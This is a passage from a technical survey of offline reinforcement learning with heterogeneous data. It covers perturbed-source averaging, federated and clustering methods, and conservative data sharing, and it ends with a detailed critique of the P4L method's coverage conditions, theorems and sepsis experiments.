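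### Sources that vary around a target

One way to link the agents is to assume that their differences are random. In *Provably Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Data Sources*, Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023) want to learn a good policy for a target environment from $K$ trajectories in each of $L$ source environments, with no data from the target. They assume that each source's rewards and transitions are drawn independently from an unknown distribution whose mean is the target's rewards and transitions. The differences between sources are then noise that averages out.

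Their algorithm, HetPEVI, is a version of penalised value iteration for problems with few enough states to count visits. For each state, action and step, it does the following:

1. It finds the $m$ sources whose records contain the pair at that step.
2. It estimates the reward and transitions separately in each of these sources.
3. It averages the $m$ estimates with equal weights, however many visits each source has.
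4. It computes the one-step update from the averages and subtracts a penalty.

Equal weights fix the Simpson example. The estimated recovery rate becomes $(0.8+0.2)/2 = 0.5$ with the drug and $(0.9+0.3)/2 = 0.6$ without it. Equal weights do not help with groups A and B, where only one group supplies data on each action.

The penalty has two parts. If $N_l$ is the number of visits in source $l$, it is

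$$c\,H\sqrt{\log(SAH/\delta)}\;\Bigg(\sqrt{\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}}\Bigg),$$

capped at $H$, where $c$ is a constant, $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The first root covers the uncertainty from having few patients in each source. The second covers the uncertainty from having few sources, which would remain even if we knew every source perfectly. With ten hospitals and 100 visits in each, the first root is 0.03 and the second is 0.32. Having 10,000 visits in each reduces the first to 0.003 and leaves the second unchanged.

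The second root is so large because Shi and colleagues allow any amount of variation between sources. If we know the sources vary little around the target, we can multiply this root by $\sigma_g$, which measures the variation.

What the data must cover is similar to pooled coverage. For every pair that the target's optimal policy visits, at least one source must visit it under its own behaviour policy and its own transitions. Shi and colleagues call this collective coverage. Let $L^\dagger$ be the smallest number of sources that cover any such pair, and let

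$$C^\dagger = \max_{s,a,h}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{l}\frac{\min\{d_h^{\pi^\star}(s,a),\,1/S\}}{d_h^l(s,a)},$$

where the sum runs over the $m$ sources that cover the pair. This averages the sources' individual ratios, whereas $C^\star_{\mathrm{avg}}$ uses the ratio to their average. A single source with few visits therefore has a large effect. If two hospitals give a pair weights of 0.1 and 0.001, the average of the reciprocals is 505, while the reciprocal of the average weight is about 20. This is the price of equal weighting.

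If each source has enough trajectories to contain the relevant pairs it can reach, the loss in the target environment is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{S\,C^\dagger}{K\,L^\dagger}} \;+\; \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{L^\dagger}},$$

ignoring logarithms. The second term does not depend on $K$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, the method needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ sources for every pair on the optimal path. Shi and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least on the order of $H^2/\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data from each source. For 20 steps and an allowed loss of 2 out of 20, these figures are 40,000 and 100 before constants. The vasopressin study learned its rule from five hospitals.

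Shi and colleagues describe the bound as meaningful whenever collective coverage holds. But if only one source covers some pair, then $L^\dagger = 1$ and the second term is $H^2$, which is larger than the maximum loss of $H$. Each pair therefore needs coverage from many sources when environments differ, whereas one source is enough when they share an environment.

The averaging also depends on why a source has data on a state-action pair. If the hospitals that use a drug are mainly those whose patients respond well to it, they are not a fair sample, and their average overestimates the target. The guarantee also concerns only the average environment, so a hospital with unusual patients can still get worse results by following the policy.

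In the main experiment, the target had two states, 20 actions and 20 steps, and Shi and colleagues generated the sources at random. HetPEVI came close to the optimal value when there were many sources and many samples. It also beat a baseline that learns a policy from each source and then picks one of the recommended actions at random. That baseline is weak, and a comparison with value iteration on the merged records would have tested the equal weighting and the second penalty more directly.

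### Sharing part of the model

Agents may also have some effects in common and others of their own. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022) work this out for hospitals in a paper whose main title, *Federated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, is the same as that of Woo and colleagues. They assume a linear MDP with two known feature vectors, $\phi_0$ with $d_0$ entries and $\phi_1$ with $d_1$ entries. In hospital $k$, the expected reward at each step is

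$$\langle\phi_0(s,a),\theta^0\rangle + \langle\phi_1(s,a),\theta^k\rangle,$$

and the transitions are linear in $\phi_1$ with coefficients specific to the hospital. The coefficients $\theta^0$ are the same everywhere. For example, $\phi_0$ could include the size of the hospital, and $\phi_1$ could include a patient's vital signs and treatment.

For any function $V$ of the next state, the one-step update in hospital $k$ is then $\langle\phi_0,\theta^0\rangle + \langle\phi_1,\bar\theta^k\rangle$, where only $\bar\theta^k$ depends on $V$. Another hospital's records therefore help estimate $\theta^0$ even if that hospital uses a different value function. This is why one exchange of data is enough:

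1. Each hospital runs penalised value iteration on its own records and obtains a preliminary value function.
2. Each hospital sends out two sets of sums for every step: products of its features, and products of its features with its regression targets.
3. Hospital $k$ repeats the value iteration on its own records, with a joint regression at each step that gives all hospitals the same $\theta^0$ and each its own $\bar\theta$.

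With $N$ patients in total and $n_k$ in hospital $k$, and data in every hospital that vary in every feature direction, the loss in hospital $k$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_0}{N} + \frac{d_1}{n_k}}.$$

Data from the other hospitals helps only with the shared part. With ten hospitals of equal size, the bound is 26% lower than for one hospital alone if five features are shared and five are specific to each hospital. It is 56% lower if nine are shared and one is specific, and 68% lower if all ten are shared.

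Zhou and colleagues also prove a version with a weaker coverage condition. Each hospital's data must cover its specific features, but the shared features need coverage only on average across hospitals. For example, we can't estimate the effect of hospital size from one hospital's records, because size is constant in them, but we can estimate it from the pooled records of hospitals of different sizes. The correlation between shared and specific features must also be small, because a hospital's data help estimate $\theta^0$ only through variation in the shared features that its specific features don't explain.

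Suppose we wrongly assumed that treatment has the same effect in groups A and B, but allowed each group its own baseline reward. Treatment never varies within a group, so we still couldn't separate its effect from the difference in baselines. We could identify the effect only if some group had tried both actions, or if we also assumed a common baseline.

Luo and colleagues make a different assumption, that the target agent's Q-function differs from an average of the other agents' Q-functions in only a few coefficients. Each round of their fitted Q-iteration estimates all agents' functions together. A penalty on the absolute differences between the target's coefficients and the average sets many of these differences to zero. When the other agents have far more data than the target, the loss has two main statistical terms, of order

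$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{n_{\mathrm{all}}}} \quad\text{and}\quad \sqrt{\frac{s\log q}{n_0}}.$$

$q$ is the number of coefficients, $s$ is the number that differ, $n_{\mathrm{all}}$ is the number of transitions from all agents in each round, and $n_0$ is the number from the target. The second term can be smaller if the total size of the differences is small. With 100 coefficients, 1,000 target transitions and 100,000 from other agents, the first term is 0.03. The second is 0.15 if five coefficients differ and 0.48 if fifty do. Using only the target's transitions gives $\sqrt{100/1000} = 0.32$. These figures omit constants, but the gain from pooling depends on the differences being sparse.

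The theory requires every agent's own data, including the target's, to vary in every feature direction for every action. Transfer then makes a covered agent's estimates more precise, but it doesn't provide coverage to an agent that lacks it. Group A doesn't meet this requirement because it has no records of treatment.

### Grouping agents before pooling

If the population consists of a few groups that each share one environment, we could find the groups and pool data only within them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, Chen, Song and Jordan (2022) first give each patient a separate linear Q-function. Their objective penalizes violations of the Bellman equation and differences between every pair of patients' coefficients. The second penalty pulls similar patients to the same coefficients but stops growing once two patients' coefficients are far apart. An ordinary clustering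 algorithm then recovers the groups, and the method improves a policy for each.

If the method finds the correct groups, the error for a group with $N_k$ patients and $T$ steps per patient shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N_kT}$. Without grouping it would shrink like $1/\sqrt{T}$. For 100 patients with ten steps each, that is the difference between 0.03 and 0.32, ignoring constants. Two conditions make this possible:

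- The gap between any two groups' coefficients must be much larger than the estimation error of a method that knows the groups. That error is of order $\sqrt{J\log(NT)/(NT)}$ for $J$ basis functions and $N$ patients.
- The data must be informative in every feature direction for every policy in the class. This is a form of all-policy coverage, and it again rules out using one patient's records to fill gaps in another's.

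In a simulation with two groups, rewards depended on the state in opposite ways in each group, and the recorded actions were chosen by coin flip. The policies learned for each group had values of 0.119 and 0.104. A single policy learned from the pooled data had a value of 0.002 in both groups because the opposite effects cancelled.

Chen, Song and Jordan also applied the method to 1,000 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients from a Boston hospital. The Bellman errors of a single linear Q-function had two peaks, near −4 and 4, while those of the grouped version had one peak near zero. They take this as evidence of two subpopulations. However, the last reward in each stay depends on whether the patient survived, so a separate fit for each patient can reflect the outcome. The groups may partly separate patients by whether they survived rather than by which treatment they need.

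*Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2022) allows the environment to change over time as well. Its motivating example is a phone app that sends health messages to trainee doctors, who may stop responding as the year goes on. The algorithm starts from a guess at when each person's environment last changed, then alternates between grouping people by their recent transitions and testing for the most recent change in each group. Finally, it learns a policy for each group from the records since that change.

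The method discards a lot of data, some of it useful. In one simulation with 50 people and 50 time points, the next state depended on the current one with a coefficient of −0.5 or 0.5 when the action was taken. One group of 25 switched from −0.5 to 0.5 at time 35, and the other switched from 0.5 to −0.5 at time 15. For the first group, the method can use about $25 \times 15 = 375$ of the 2,500 transitions. It ignores the second group's first 15 time points, which also had a coefficient of 0.5. For each group, it leaves out as many relevant transitions as it uses.

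Finding the groups also requires long records. Hu and colleagues show that the share of misclassified people goes to zero as the records get longer, but generally not if the length is fixed and only the number of people grows. For example, suppose a drug stabilises a patient within an hour with probability 0.75 in one group and 0.25 in another of equal size. With one treated hour per patient, the best possible guess puts a quarter of patients in the wrong group even if both probabilities are known exactly, so data from more patients would not help. In a simulation modelled on the trainee study, with 150 people and 26 weekly records each, the method usually recovered the groups perfectly when treatment effects were strong. With weak effects, it scored slightly above 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

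In the main simulation of Hu and colleagues, separating the groups produced policies with nearly as much reward as policies learned using the true groups and change points. Policies that ignored either the groups or the change points did significantly worse. But when the two groups had different dynamics and the same optimal policy, the policy learned from all the data did best, because it used the most records. A difference between environments matters for the decision only if it changes which action is best, and clustering methods can split groups that should be pooled.

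Clustering would remove the bias by separating groups A and B, but it would also leave A with no records of treatment. Pooling within groups extends coverage only if members of the same group received different treatments. Miao, Shahbaba and Qu (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Individual Optimal Policy from Heterogeneous Data*, build their latent-variable method on such within-group coverage.

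### Sharing data between tasks

In the mildest case, all agents have the same transitions and only the rewards differ. If the learner knows each reward function, it can recompute the rewards in another agent's records and use those records as its own. The theory for identical environments then applies, so extra records should do little harm to a method with a suitable penalty. But in an influential early experiment, Yu, Kumar and colleagues found that extra records could do a great deal of harm in practice (*Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

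Yu and colleagues used conservative Q-learning to train a simulated two-legged robot to run forward, run backward and jump. They trained it either on each task's own data or on all the data with recomputed rewards. The data came from policies of different quality. The table gives the average return over the three tasks and the average divergence between the learned policy and the behaviour policy of its training data.

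| Data for running forward, running backward and jumping | Return, own data | Return, all data | Divergence, own data | Divergence, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality for all three | 1,300 | 1,113 | 3.9 | 13.0 |
| Mediocre for all three | 285 | 748 | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| Mixed, mediocre and expert | 927 | 781 | 2.2 | 15.8 |

In the last row, the jumping task had 5,000 expert transitions, and pooling added about 141,000 lower-quality transitions from the other tasks. The return for jumping fell from 1,575 to 885, even though the pooled data still included all the expert transitions.

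Yu and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's penalty for departing from the behaviour policy of the training data. After sharing, that policy mostly runs, so a policy that jumps well diverges far from it, even though the data cover the jumping policy as well as before. This is the weakness of behaviour regularisation discussed earlier, since a penalty based on visit counts would not grow when other records are added. But divergence does not fully explain the result, because it also rose when the data were mediocre for all three tasks, and there sharing more than doubled the return.

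Their remedy, conservative data sharing, adds a transition to a task only if its estimated Q-value for that task, after the penalty, is above a chosen quantile of the values in the task's own data. They tested it on the two-legged robot with the mixed, mediocre and expert data and on three other sets of simulated tasks. The figures below are average returns for the robot and success rates for the rest.

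| Tasks | Own data | All data | Conservative sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, average | 927 | 781 | 1,014 |
| Two-legged robot, jumping | 1,575 | 885 | 1,418 |
| Opening and closing doors and drawers | 33% | 59% | 70% |
| Medium maze, data sorted by goal | 17% | 12% | 19% |
| Lifting and placing objects from camera images | 61% | 66% | 75% |
| Placing an object in a bowl, from the last set | 80% | 71% | 81% |

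Sharing everything helped most with the doors and drawers, where two of the four tasks had only 2,000 transitions and the robot received a reward only on success. It hurt performance on jumping, the medium maze and placing objects in a bowl. Of the three methods in the table, conservative sharing had the best average in each of these sets of tasks, but it still did worse at jumping than training on the expert data alone. The differences are often small compared with the variation between runs. Most tasks had six runs, and those with camera images had three.

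The selection rule requires a known reward function and the same dynamics in every task. Yu and colleagues leave differing dynamics to future work. In medicine, the reward condition is easy to meet because the analyst defines the reward and can compute it for any hospital's records. The dynamics condition is harder to meet because hospitals differ mainly in how their patients respond to treatment.

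## A shared Q-function for a population with hidden subgroups

Clustering methods sort people into groups and learn each group's policy from that group's records alone. Miao and colleagues instead fit one Q-function and one policy for everybody, and let both depend on a few unknown numbers attached to each person. They call the method Penalized Pessimistic Personalized Policy Learning, or P4L. They first posted the paper in May 2025 and have revised it since. The proofs in the October 2026 version require more of the records than the March 2026 version stated.

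### One function for many people

Suppose the records contain $T$ steps for each of $N$ people. Person $i$ has a latent variable $u^i$, a short list of unrecorded numbers that the method has to estimate. The policy $\pi(a\mid s;u)$ and the Q-function $Q(s,a;u)$ both depend on this variable, so two people in the same state can get different treatments if their latent variables differ.

Miao and colleagues compare this to a mixed-effects model, in which some coefficients are shared and others vary by person. Their example with several decisions is a linear MDP in which everyone has the same features, but each person's reward and transition coefficients deviate from a common average. Each person's Q-function is then linear in the shared features, and the latent variable can represent that person's deviations.

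The theory assumes that people fall into $K$ groups. Group $k$ makes up a fraction $p_k$ of the population, and its members have the same transitions, rewards and latent value $v^k$, which is the group's centre.

Suppose the toy shock problem has two equally large groups. In the first, the drug stabilises a patient with probability 0.75 and waiting does so with probability 0.25, as before. In the second, the probabilities are swapped. A policy that sees only whether the patient is stable can do no better than choose between the drug and waiting by a coin flip every hour, which has value 3.33 in both groups. A policy that also uses the latent variable can add the drug in the first group and wait in the second, which has value 3.75 in both.

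### Choosing the policy and the groups together

P4L tests a candidate $Q$ with the weighted Bellman errors of marginalised importance sampling, averaged over everybody's records:

$$\hat\Phi(Q,f,\pi,u) = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f(s_t^i,a_t^i;u^i)\,\big(r_t^i + \gamma Q(s_{t+1}^i,\pi;u^i) - Q(s_t^i,a_t^i;u^i)\big).$$

The weight function $f$ comes from a class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. With unlimited data, $\hat\Phi$ becomes the sum over groups of $p_k$ times group $k$'s weighted average Bellman error.

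The method then works like version-space pessimism, with these weighted averages in place of squared Bellman errors:

1. For each policy $\pi$ and each choice of latent variables $u$, keep every $Q$ in a class $\mathcal{Q}$ for which $\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\hat\Phi(Q,f,\pi,u) \le \alpha$. These functions form the uncertainty set $\Omega(\pi,u)$.
2. Score the pair $(\pi,u)$ by the lowest total starting value that any function in the set gives.
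3. Return the pair with the highest score, after subtracting a penalty that encourages grouping.

In symbols, P4L solves

$$\max_{\pi,u,v}\;\min_{Q\in\Omega(\pi,u)}\;(1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[Q(s,\pi;u^i)\big]\;-\;\mu\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{k\le K}\|u^i-v^k\|^2.$$

The penalty pulls each person's estimates towards the nearest of $K$ centres, which the method also estimates. For 1,000 people and three centres this takes 3,000 comparisons, against 499,500 for the pairwise penalty of Chen, Song and Jordan. Pulling the estimates towards several centres also biases them less than pulling them all towards one.

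The constraint on $Q$ makes the problem hard to solve directly, so the algorithm replaces it with a penalty on violations, weighted by $\lambda$. It alternates between updating $f$ to find the largest weighted Bellman error, updating $Q$ to lower the starting value while keeping that error small, and then updating $\lambda$, the policy, the latent variables and the centres. The centres come from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm that may not find the best grouping.

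### What the two function classes must contain

P4L does not need Bellman completeness. It replaces completeness with requirements on $\mathcal{Q}$ and $\mathcal{F}$ that apply to the whole population at once.

For every policy in the class and every set of centres, $\mathcal{Q}$ must contain a single function that equals group 1's true Q-function at $v^1$, group 2's at $v^2$, and so on. Containing each group's Q-function separately is not enough. In the toy problem with two groups, suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only two functions, one under which the drug works at both centres and one under which it fails at both. Each group's true Q-function then appears in the class, but either function is wrong about one of the groups.

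The condition must hold for every set of centres because the latent values have no meaning of their own. The algorithm chooses where to place the centres, so the class must be able to describe the groups under any placement, including one with two centres swapped. The condition must also hold for every policy, for the same reason as in the version-space method.

Joint realizability need not make the class unmanageably large. If three groups had nothing in common and each had a thousand candidate Q-functions, there would be a billion combinations, but the logarithm of the class size, which appears in an error bound, would rise only from about 7 to about 21. Excluding some combinations makes the class smaller but requires stronger assumptions about how the groups resemble one another.

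The requirement on $\mathcal{F}$ concerns only the optimal policy $\pi_*$. Let $d_*^k$ be its occupancy in group $k$ and $\bar d^k$ the average data distribution of that group's members. The class must contain a single weight function $f_*$ with

$$f_*(s,a;v^k) = \frac{d_*^k(s,a)}{\bar d^k(s,a)}\quad\text{for every group } k.$$

The density ratios must be bounded, because the functions in $\mathcal{F}$ are. They must belong to one function because the test in step 1 looks for the worst $f$ on the records of all groups together. With $f_*$, the value-error identity, applied in each group and then averaged, gives

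$$J(\pi_*) - V_Q(\pi_*) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar d^k}\big[f_*\cdot(\text{Bellman error in group } k)\big],$$

where $V_Q$ is the average starting value according to $Q$ and the Bellman error counts the update minus $Q$. Here $J$ is the average over people of the discounted return times $1-\gamma$, so it lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. The right-hand side is what the test limits to about $\alpha$. If different members of $\mathcal{F}$ represented the ratios of different groups, an error in one group could hide behind an error of the opposite sign in another.

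Errors can cancel between groups even when $f_*$ is in the class. A function that undervalues the optimal policy by 0.2 in one group and overvalues it by 0.2 in another of equal size has an average error of zero. The guarantees therefore apply to averages over the population.

### Whose records must cover the policy

In the March 2026 text, the denominator of the density ratio is the population's average data distribution. Miao and colleagues explain that each state-action pair relevant to a person's target policy need only be "visited by at least one person in the population". They say borrowing from other individuals is often more realistic than requiring each patient's record to cover that patient's own policy. At NeurIPS 2025, they presented their condition as a weak form of partial coverage.

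The October 2026 proofs use $\bar d^k$, so somebody in the same group must have visited the pair.

The narrower condition is necessary. Each record shows how one person's environment responded, and the Bellman error in the formula is for group $k$'s environment, so we can estimate it only from records of group $k$'s members. For example, groups A and B respond to treatment in opposite ways, and doctors treated only patients in B. The population-wide ratio for treating A is therefore 2, which satisfies the March condition, but we cannot tell from the records whether A should be treated.

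Without coverage inside the group, P4L would probably give treating A the lowest value that $\mathcal{Q}$ allows, and so recommend no treatment.

The function class can still let data from one group inform estimates for another. If every function in $\mathcal{Q}$ gave treatment the same reward in all groups, the treated patients in B would also determine the value of treatment for A. Here that restriction is false, but no one could detect this from the records, because they contain no treated patient from A.

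The March text also gives each group a single behaviour policy and assumes that every record is stationary, meaning that the state-action pairs have the same distribution at every step. All members of a group then have the same data distribution, so pooling adds records but no coverage, because a pair that one member never visits is missing from the others' records too. The October proofs let members of a group have different behaviour policies. If half the doctors of one group always add the drug and half always wait, the group's data cover both choices, as pooled data from agents in one shared environment can.

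### The guarantee when the groups are known

The first two theorems concern a version of P4L that knows who belongs to which group. Theorem 1 sets the tolerance $\alpha$ so that, with high probability, the true Q-function of every candidate policy stays in its uncertainty set. Apart from logarithms, $\alpha$ is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathfrak{C}}{\zeta N T}},$$

where $\mathfrak{C}$ measures the size of the function and policy classes, and $\zeta$ measures how quickly a person's record becomes independent of its own past.

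Theorem 2 bounds the average regret, the loss against the best policy in the class. The score divided by $N$ is a lower bound on value, so the regret is at most the amount by which it underestimates the value of the comparator $\pi_*$. Because $f_*$ is in $\mathcal{F}$ and each group's records cover $\pi_*$, this amount is at most $\tfrac54\alpha$.

Regret therefore shrinks like $(NT)^{-1/2}$, so a larger $N$ can make up for a smaller $T$. For 1,000 people with 100 steps each, this rate is about 0.003, on a scale where regret runs from 0 to 1. With the constants included, among them the factor of 44 in the October proof, the 95% bound on regret is about 1.8, which is above the maximum possible regret even for the simplest possible function class and independent steps.

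Miao and colleagues attribute the bound's improvement with $N$ to the shared structure. But if the groups are known, learning a separate policy for each one also gives a regret that falls with $N$. Group $k$ has $Np_kT$ steps and a regret of about $(Np_kT)^{-1/2}$, which averages over the population to at most $\sqrt{K}\,(NT)^{-1/2}$. For three groups, that is at most about 1.7 times the rate of P4L. The theorem contains logarithmic factors summed over the $K$ groups, so it does not show that a shared Q-function beats separate ones. A shared function might still do better in practice if the groups are similar, and the experiments give some evidence of this.

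### When nobody knows the groups

Theorem 3 covers the case that P4L was designed for. It shows that the penalised problem has some local solution whose regret is also of order $\alpha$. A local solution is one that no small change can improve. The theorem doesn't show that this solution is the best one overall, or that the algorithm finds it.

The October proof shows why the claim stops there:

1. It considers only solutions in which each person's latent variable lies within a small distance of the centre of that person's true group.
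2. It takes the best solution in this region.
3. It shows that a strong penalty pulls everyone well inside the region, so the boundary plays no role and the solution is also a local optimum of the whole problem.

The true groups enter at step 1. The proof uses them to construct the region, and the algorithm doesn't have them.

The proof also requires the penalty coefficient $\mu$ to grow faster than $1/\alpha^2$, which is faster than $NT$ up to logarithmic factors, while the rest of the objective always lies between $-N$ and $N$. To change groups, a latent variable has to pass a point whose distance from both centres is at least half the distance between them. With long records, the penalty at that point exceeds anything the move could gain, so a method that only takes small uphill steps would leave everyone in their initial group. The K-means step in P4L can make jumps, but there is no theorem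 on where they lead.

Looking for the global optimum instead can be worse. Suppose each patient has a single record, and a coin flip decides who gets a drug. In one half of the population, 60% recover with the drug and 40% without it. In the other half, the rates are reversed. Suppose the grouping puts the treated patients who recovered and the untreated ones who didn't at one centre, and everybody else at the other. Then every treated patient at the first centre recovered, as did every untreated patient at the second. A function that predicts these outcomes fits all records perfectly, so the policy of giving the drug only at the first centre scores 1, while the true grouping scores about 0.6. The policy's actual recovery rate would be 0.52, little better than a coin flip.

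When each person has a long record, luck evens out, so sorting people by luck stops working. The March version of Theorem 3 assumes long records, with $T$ much larger than $N$. The October proof drops this condition, and its sampling bound holds for records of any length. This is possible only because the theorem concerns a solution near the true groups. Hu and colleagues had shown that with short records, some people generally stay in the wrong group no matter how many others join the study. According to *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a survey that discusses P4L, short trajectories may be enough to learn a population's structure while person-specific effects remain weakly identified.

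Long records do not always solve the problem either. The table shows four equally common types of patient, with enough records of each type to know its recovery rates exactly.

| Patients in the records | Recovery rate | Group, if world 1 is true | Group, if world 2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| always treated | 75% | 1 | 1 |
| always treated | 35% | 2 | 2 |
| never treated | 65% | 2 | 1 |
| never treated | 25% | 1 | 2 |

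In world 1, treatment raises the recovery rate from 25% to 75% in group 1 and lowers it from 65% to 35% in group 2. In world 2, treatment raises the recovery rate by ten points in both groups. In both worlds, the members of each group jointly cover both actions. The two worlds produce identical records, so no algorithm can tell which one is true. If we wrongly assume world 1, half the patients go without a treatment that would have raised their recovery rate by ten points, and if we wrongly assume world 2, half the patients get a treatment that lowers theirs by thirty points.

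P4L gives the first of these two groupings a higher score because it implies an average recovery rate of 70% instead of 55%. P4L is pessimistic about Q-functions, but it is optimistic about who belongs in the same group because it picks the latent variables that maximize the score.

The example also shows that pooling extends within-group coverage most when members of a group received different treatments. But to establish from the data that two people belong to the same group, we have to see them respond alike to the same treatment in the same state. The method therefore needs some overlap between patients' records, or a reason outside the data to assume the patients are alike.

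Theorem 4 extends the guarantee to the version of the problem that penalizes violations, which is the one the algorithm works on. The theorem requires $\mathcal{Q}$ to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Because a weighted average Bellman error is linear in $Q$, convexity ensures that the two versions have the same optimal value near the true groups. The October proof of Theorem 3 also uses convexity. Linear classes are convex, but classes of neural networks of a fixed size generally aren't, although the algorithm allows them.

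### What a small group can expect

The comparator is optimal in every group, so no group's regret can be negative. If the average regret is at most $\alpha$, the regret of group $k$ is therefore at most $\alpha/p_k$, up to a constant (Corollary 1). The October proof extends this bound to each member of the group.

The bound is weak for small groups. With 1,000 people, 100 steps each, and a group that makes up a tenth of the population, the group's bound is $0.0032/0.1$, or about 0.032, ignoring constants and logarithms. If we knew who was in the group, using only its 10,000 steps would give a bound of 0.010. Using only one person's 100 steps would give 0.1, provided that they cover a good policy for that person. So P4L's bound is better than the single-person bound here only if the group has more than about 32 members, or 3% of the population.

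This happens because the objective adds up everyone's value, so a gain for a large group can outweigh a loss for a small one. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups could overwhelm small ones. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* recommends criteria that evaluate subgroups or the worst-off individuals, because a good average can hide poor results for rare ones.

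### Simulated groups and balancing poles

Miao and colleagues first test P4L on an artificial problem with three groups. The state is a pair of numbers, there are two actions, and the groups differ only in how each number affects the other at the next step. The data cover 30 or 60 people with 50, 100 or 200 steps each, and the recorded actions were chosen by coin flip. They compare P4L with fitted Q-iteration and V-learning, which each learn one policy for everybody, and with the clustering method of Chen, Song and Jordan.

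Both methods that allow for groups outperform the two that don't. With the correct number of centres, P4L usually achieves higher returns than the clustering method, and its results vary less from run to run. Returns fall only slightly with too many centres but a lot with too few, because people with different dynamics then have to share a centre.

The second test is CartPole, a standard problem in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 300 steps. Each dataset mixes 100 trajectories from each of three versions of the cart, which differ in the force of a push, the length of the pole or both. The table gives the average number of steps over the three versions.

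| Method | Force varies | Pole length varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| P4L, 2 centres | 84 | 134 | 178 |
| P4L, 3 centres (correct) | 167 | 187 | 211 |
| P4L, 4 centres | 140 | 180 | 157 |
| P4L, 5 centres | 147 | 172 | 177 |
| P4L, number chosen from the data | 162 | 178 | 176 |
| Clustering method | 153 | 179 | 164 |
| Fitted Q-iteration | 77 | 133 | 151 |
| V-learning | 66 | 146 | 124 |

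When the force varies, P4L with two centres balances the pole for only half as long as with three, and does hardly better than fitted Q-iteration. Extra centres also hurt, unlike in the first test. With three centres, P4L beats the clustering method on eight of the nine carts, but with four or five centres it does so on only three carts.

In practice, the number of subgroups is unknown. Miao and colleagues suggest estimating each person's transitions separately and clustering the estimates. This also beats the clustering method on eight of nine carts, but each difference is smaller than the two methods' combined standard errors. The procedure needs enough data on each person to estimate their transitions, but people with few records have the greatest need to borrow data from others.

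Neither experiment tests whether group members can fill gaps in each other's records. In the artificial problem, everyone keeps trying both actions, so each person's data cover every policy. In CartPole, the behaviour policy as described makes every cart push in the direction the pole leans. Each state in the data therefore comes with only one action, and any policy that sometimes pushes the other way has an infinite density ratio. P4L still learns to balance the pole fairly well, which the theorem's coverage condition does not explain. Presumably its smooth basis functions extrapolate from one state to its neighbours.

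### Sepsis records

The last experiment uses records of sepsis patients from five intensive-care units at a Boston hospital. Miao and colleagues kept the 16,356 patients with at least three time points, spaced four hours apart. They compressed 41 measurements into ten components and added the SOFA score, which rates organ failure and is higher for sicker patients. The nine actions combine three levels of intravenous fluid with three levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is the negative of the next SOFA score, and the discount factor is 0.8.

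Nobody has treated patients with these policies, so Miao and colleagues estimated the outcomes with PerSim, a 2021 method that learns a simulator for each patient from the records. They drew 1,000 admissions at random, learned the policies, ran them in the simulators, and repeated this five times.

| Policy | Value (standard error) |
|---|---|
| P4L | −5.40 (2.10) |
| Doctors' decisions | −6.13 (1.82) |
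| Clustering method | −6.54 (2.31) |
| Fitted Q-iteration | −7.09 (2.65) |
| V-learning | −7.32 (2.55) |

The reported results don't support Miao and colleagues' conclusion that P4L leads to better treatment decisions. P4L is ahead of the doctors by 0.73, and each of the two standard errors is more than twice that difference. If the figures in brackets are actually standard deviations over the five runs, the standard errors would be about 0.9 and 0.8, still larger than the difference. A run-by-run comparison could be more precise, since all methods may have faced the same patients, but the published summary doesn't include one.

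The simulator is also a problem, and more runs would not fix it. It was trained on the same archive as the policies, and to evaluate them it has to predict the effects of treatments that the doctors did not choose. Where the archive covers such treatments poorly, the simulator extrapolates, and a policy can get a high value by exploiting its errors. The doctors' decisions stay close to the data, so the estimate of their value depends less on extrapolation. The ranking therefore compares one estimate that the records support fairly well with four that they support less.

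Using the SOFA score as the reward adds to the doubt, because the score counts treatment with vasopressors as a sign of failing circulation. A policy can improve the score by giving less of these drugs, whether or not the patient is better off. Doctors also give more of them to patients who look worse, including in ways that the measurements miss. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* points out that latent variables do not solve this, because they describe lasting differences between people and not what a doctor saw on a particular night.

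The theory also fits this setting poorly. Septic patients arrive very ill and then recover or die, so their records are not stationary. With 1,000 admissions, the March condition that records have more time steps than there are people would require stays of more than 4,000 hours, or over five months.

### New patients and open questions

P4L learns a latent variable for each person in the archive, so it can't recommend actions for anyone else. Miao and colleagues propose collecting some transitions from a new person, assigning that person to a group and then following the group's policy, but they leave the details to later work. This is a serious limitation in intensive care, where the first decisions come before there is any data for assigning the patient to a group. The method suits people or machines that generate data for a long time and keep needing decisions, such as users of a phone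 app for a chronic disease or robots in slowly changing environments.

Miao and colleagues prove no lower bound, so nobody knows whether the loss of accuracy for small groups is unavoidable or comes from their objective. They suggest that a technique from a 2023 paper on data from a single environment could relax the coverage condition, but it would require assuming Bellman completeness again. They also list unmeasured confounding and environments that change over time as unsolved problems. Miao and colleagues say that learning from the most recent stable period, as Hu and colleagues do, does not guarantee a good policy in the long run.
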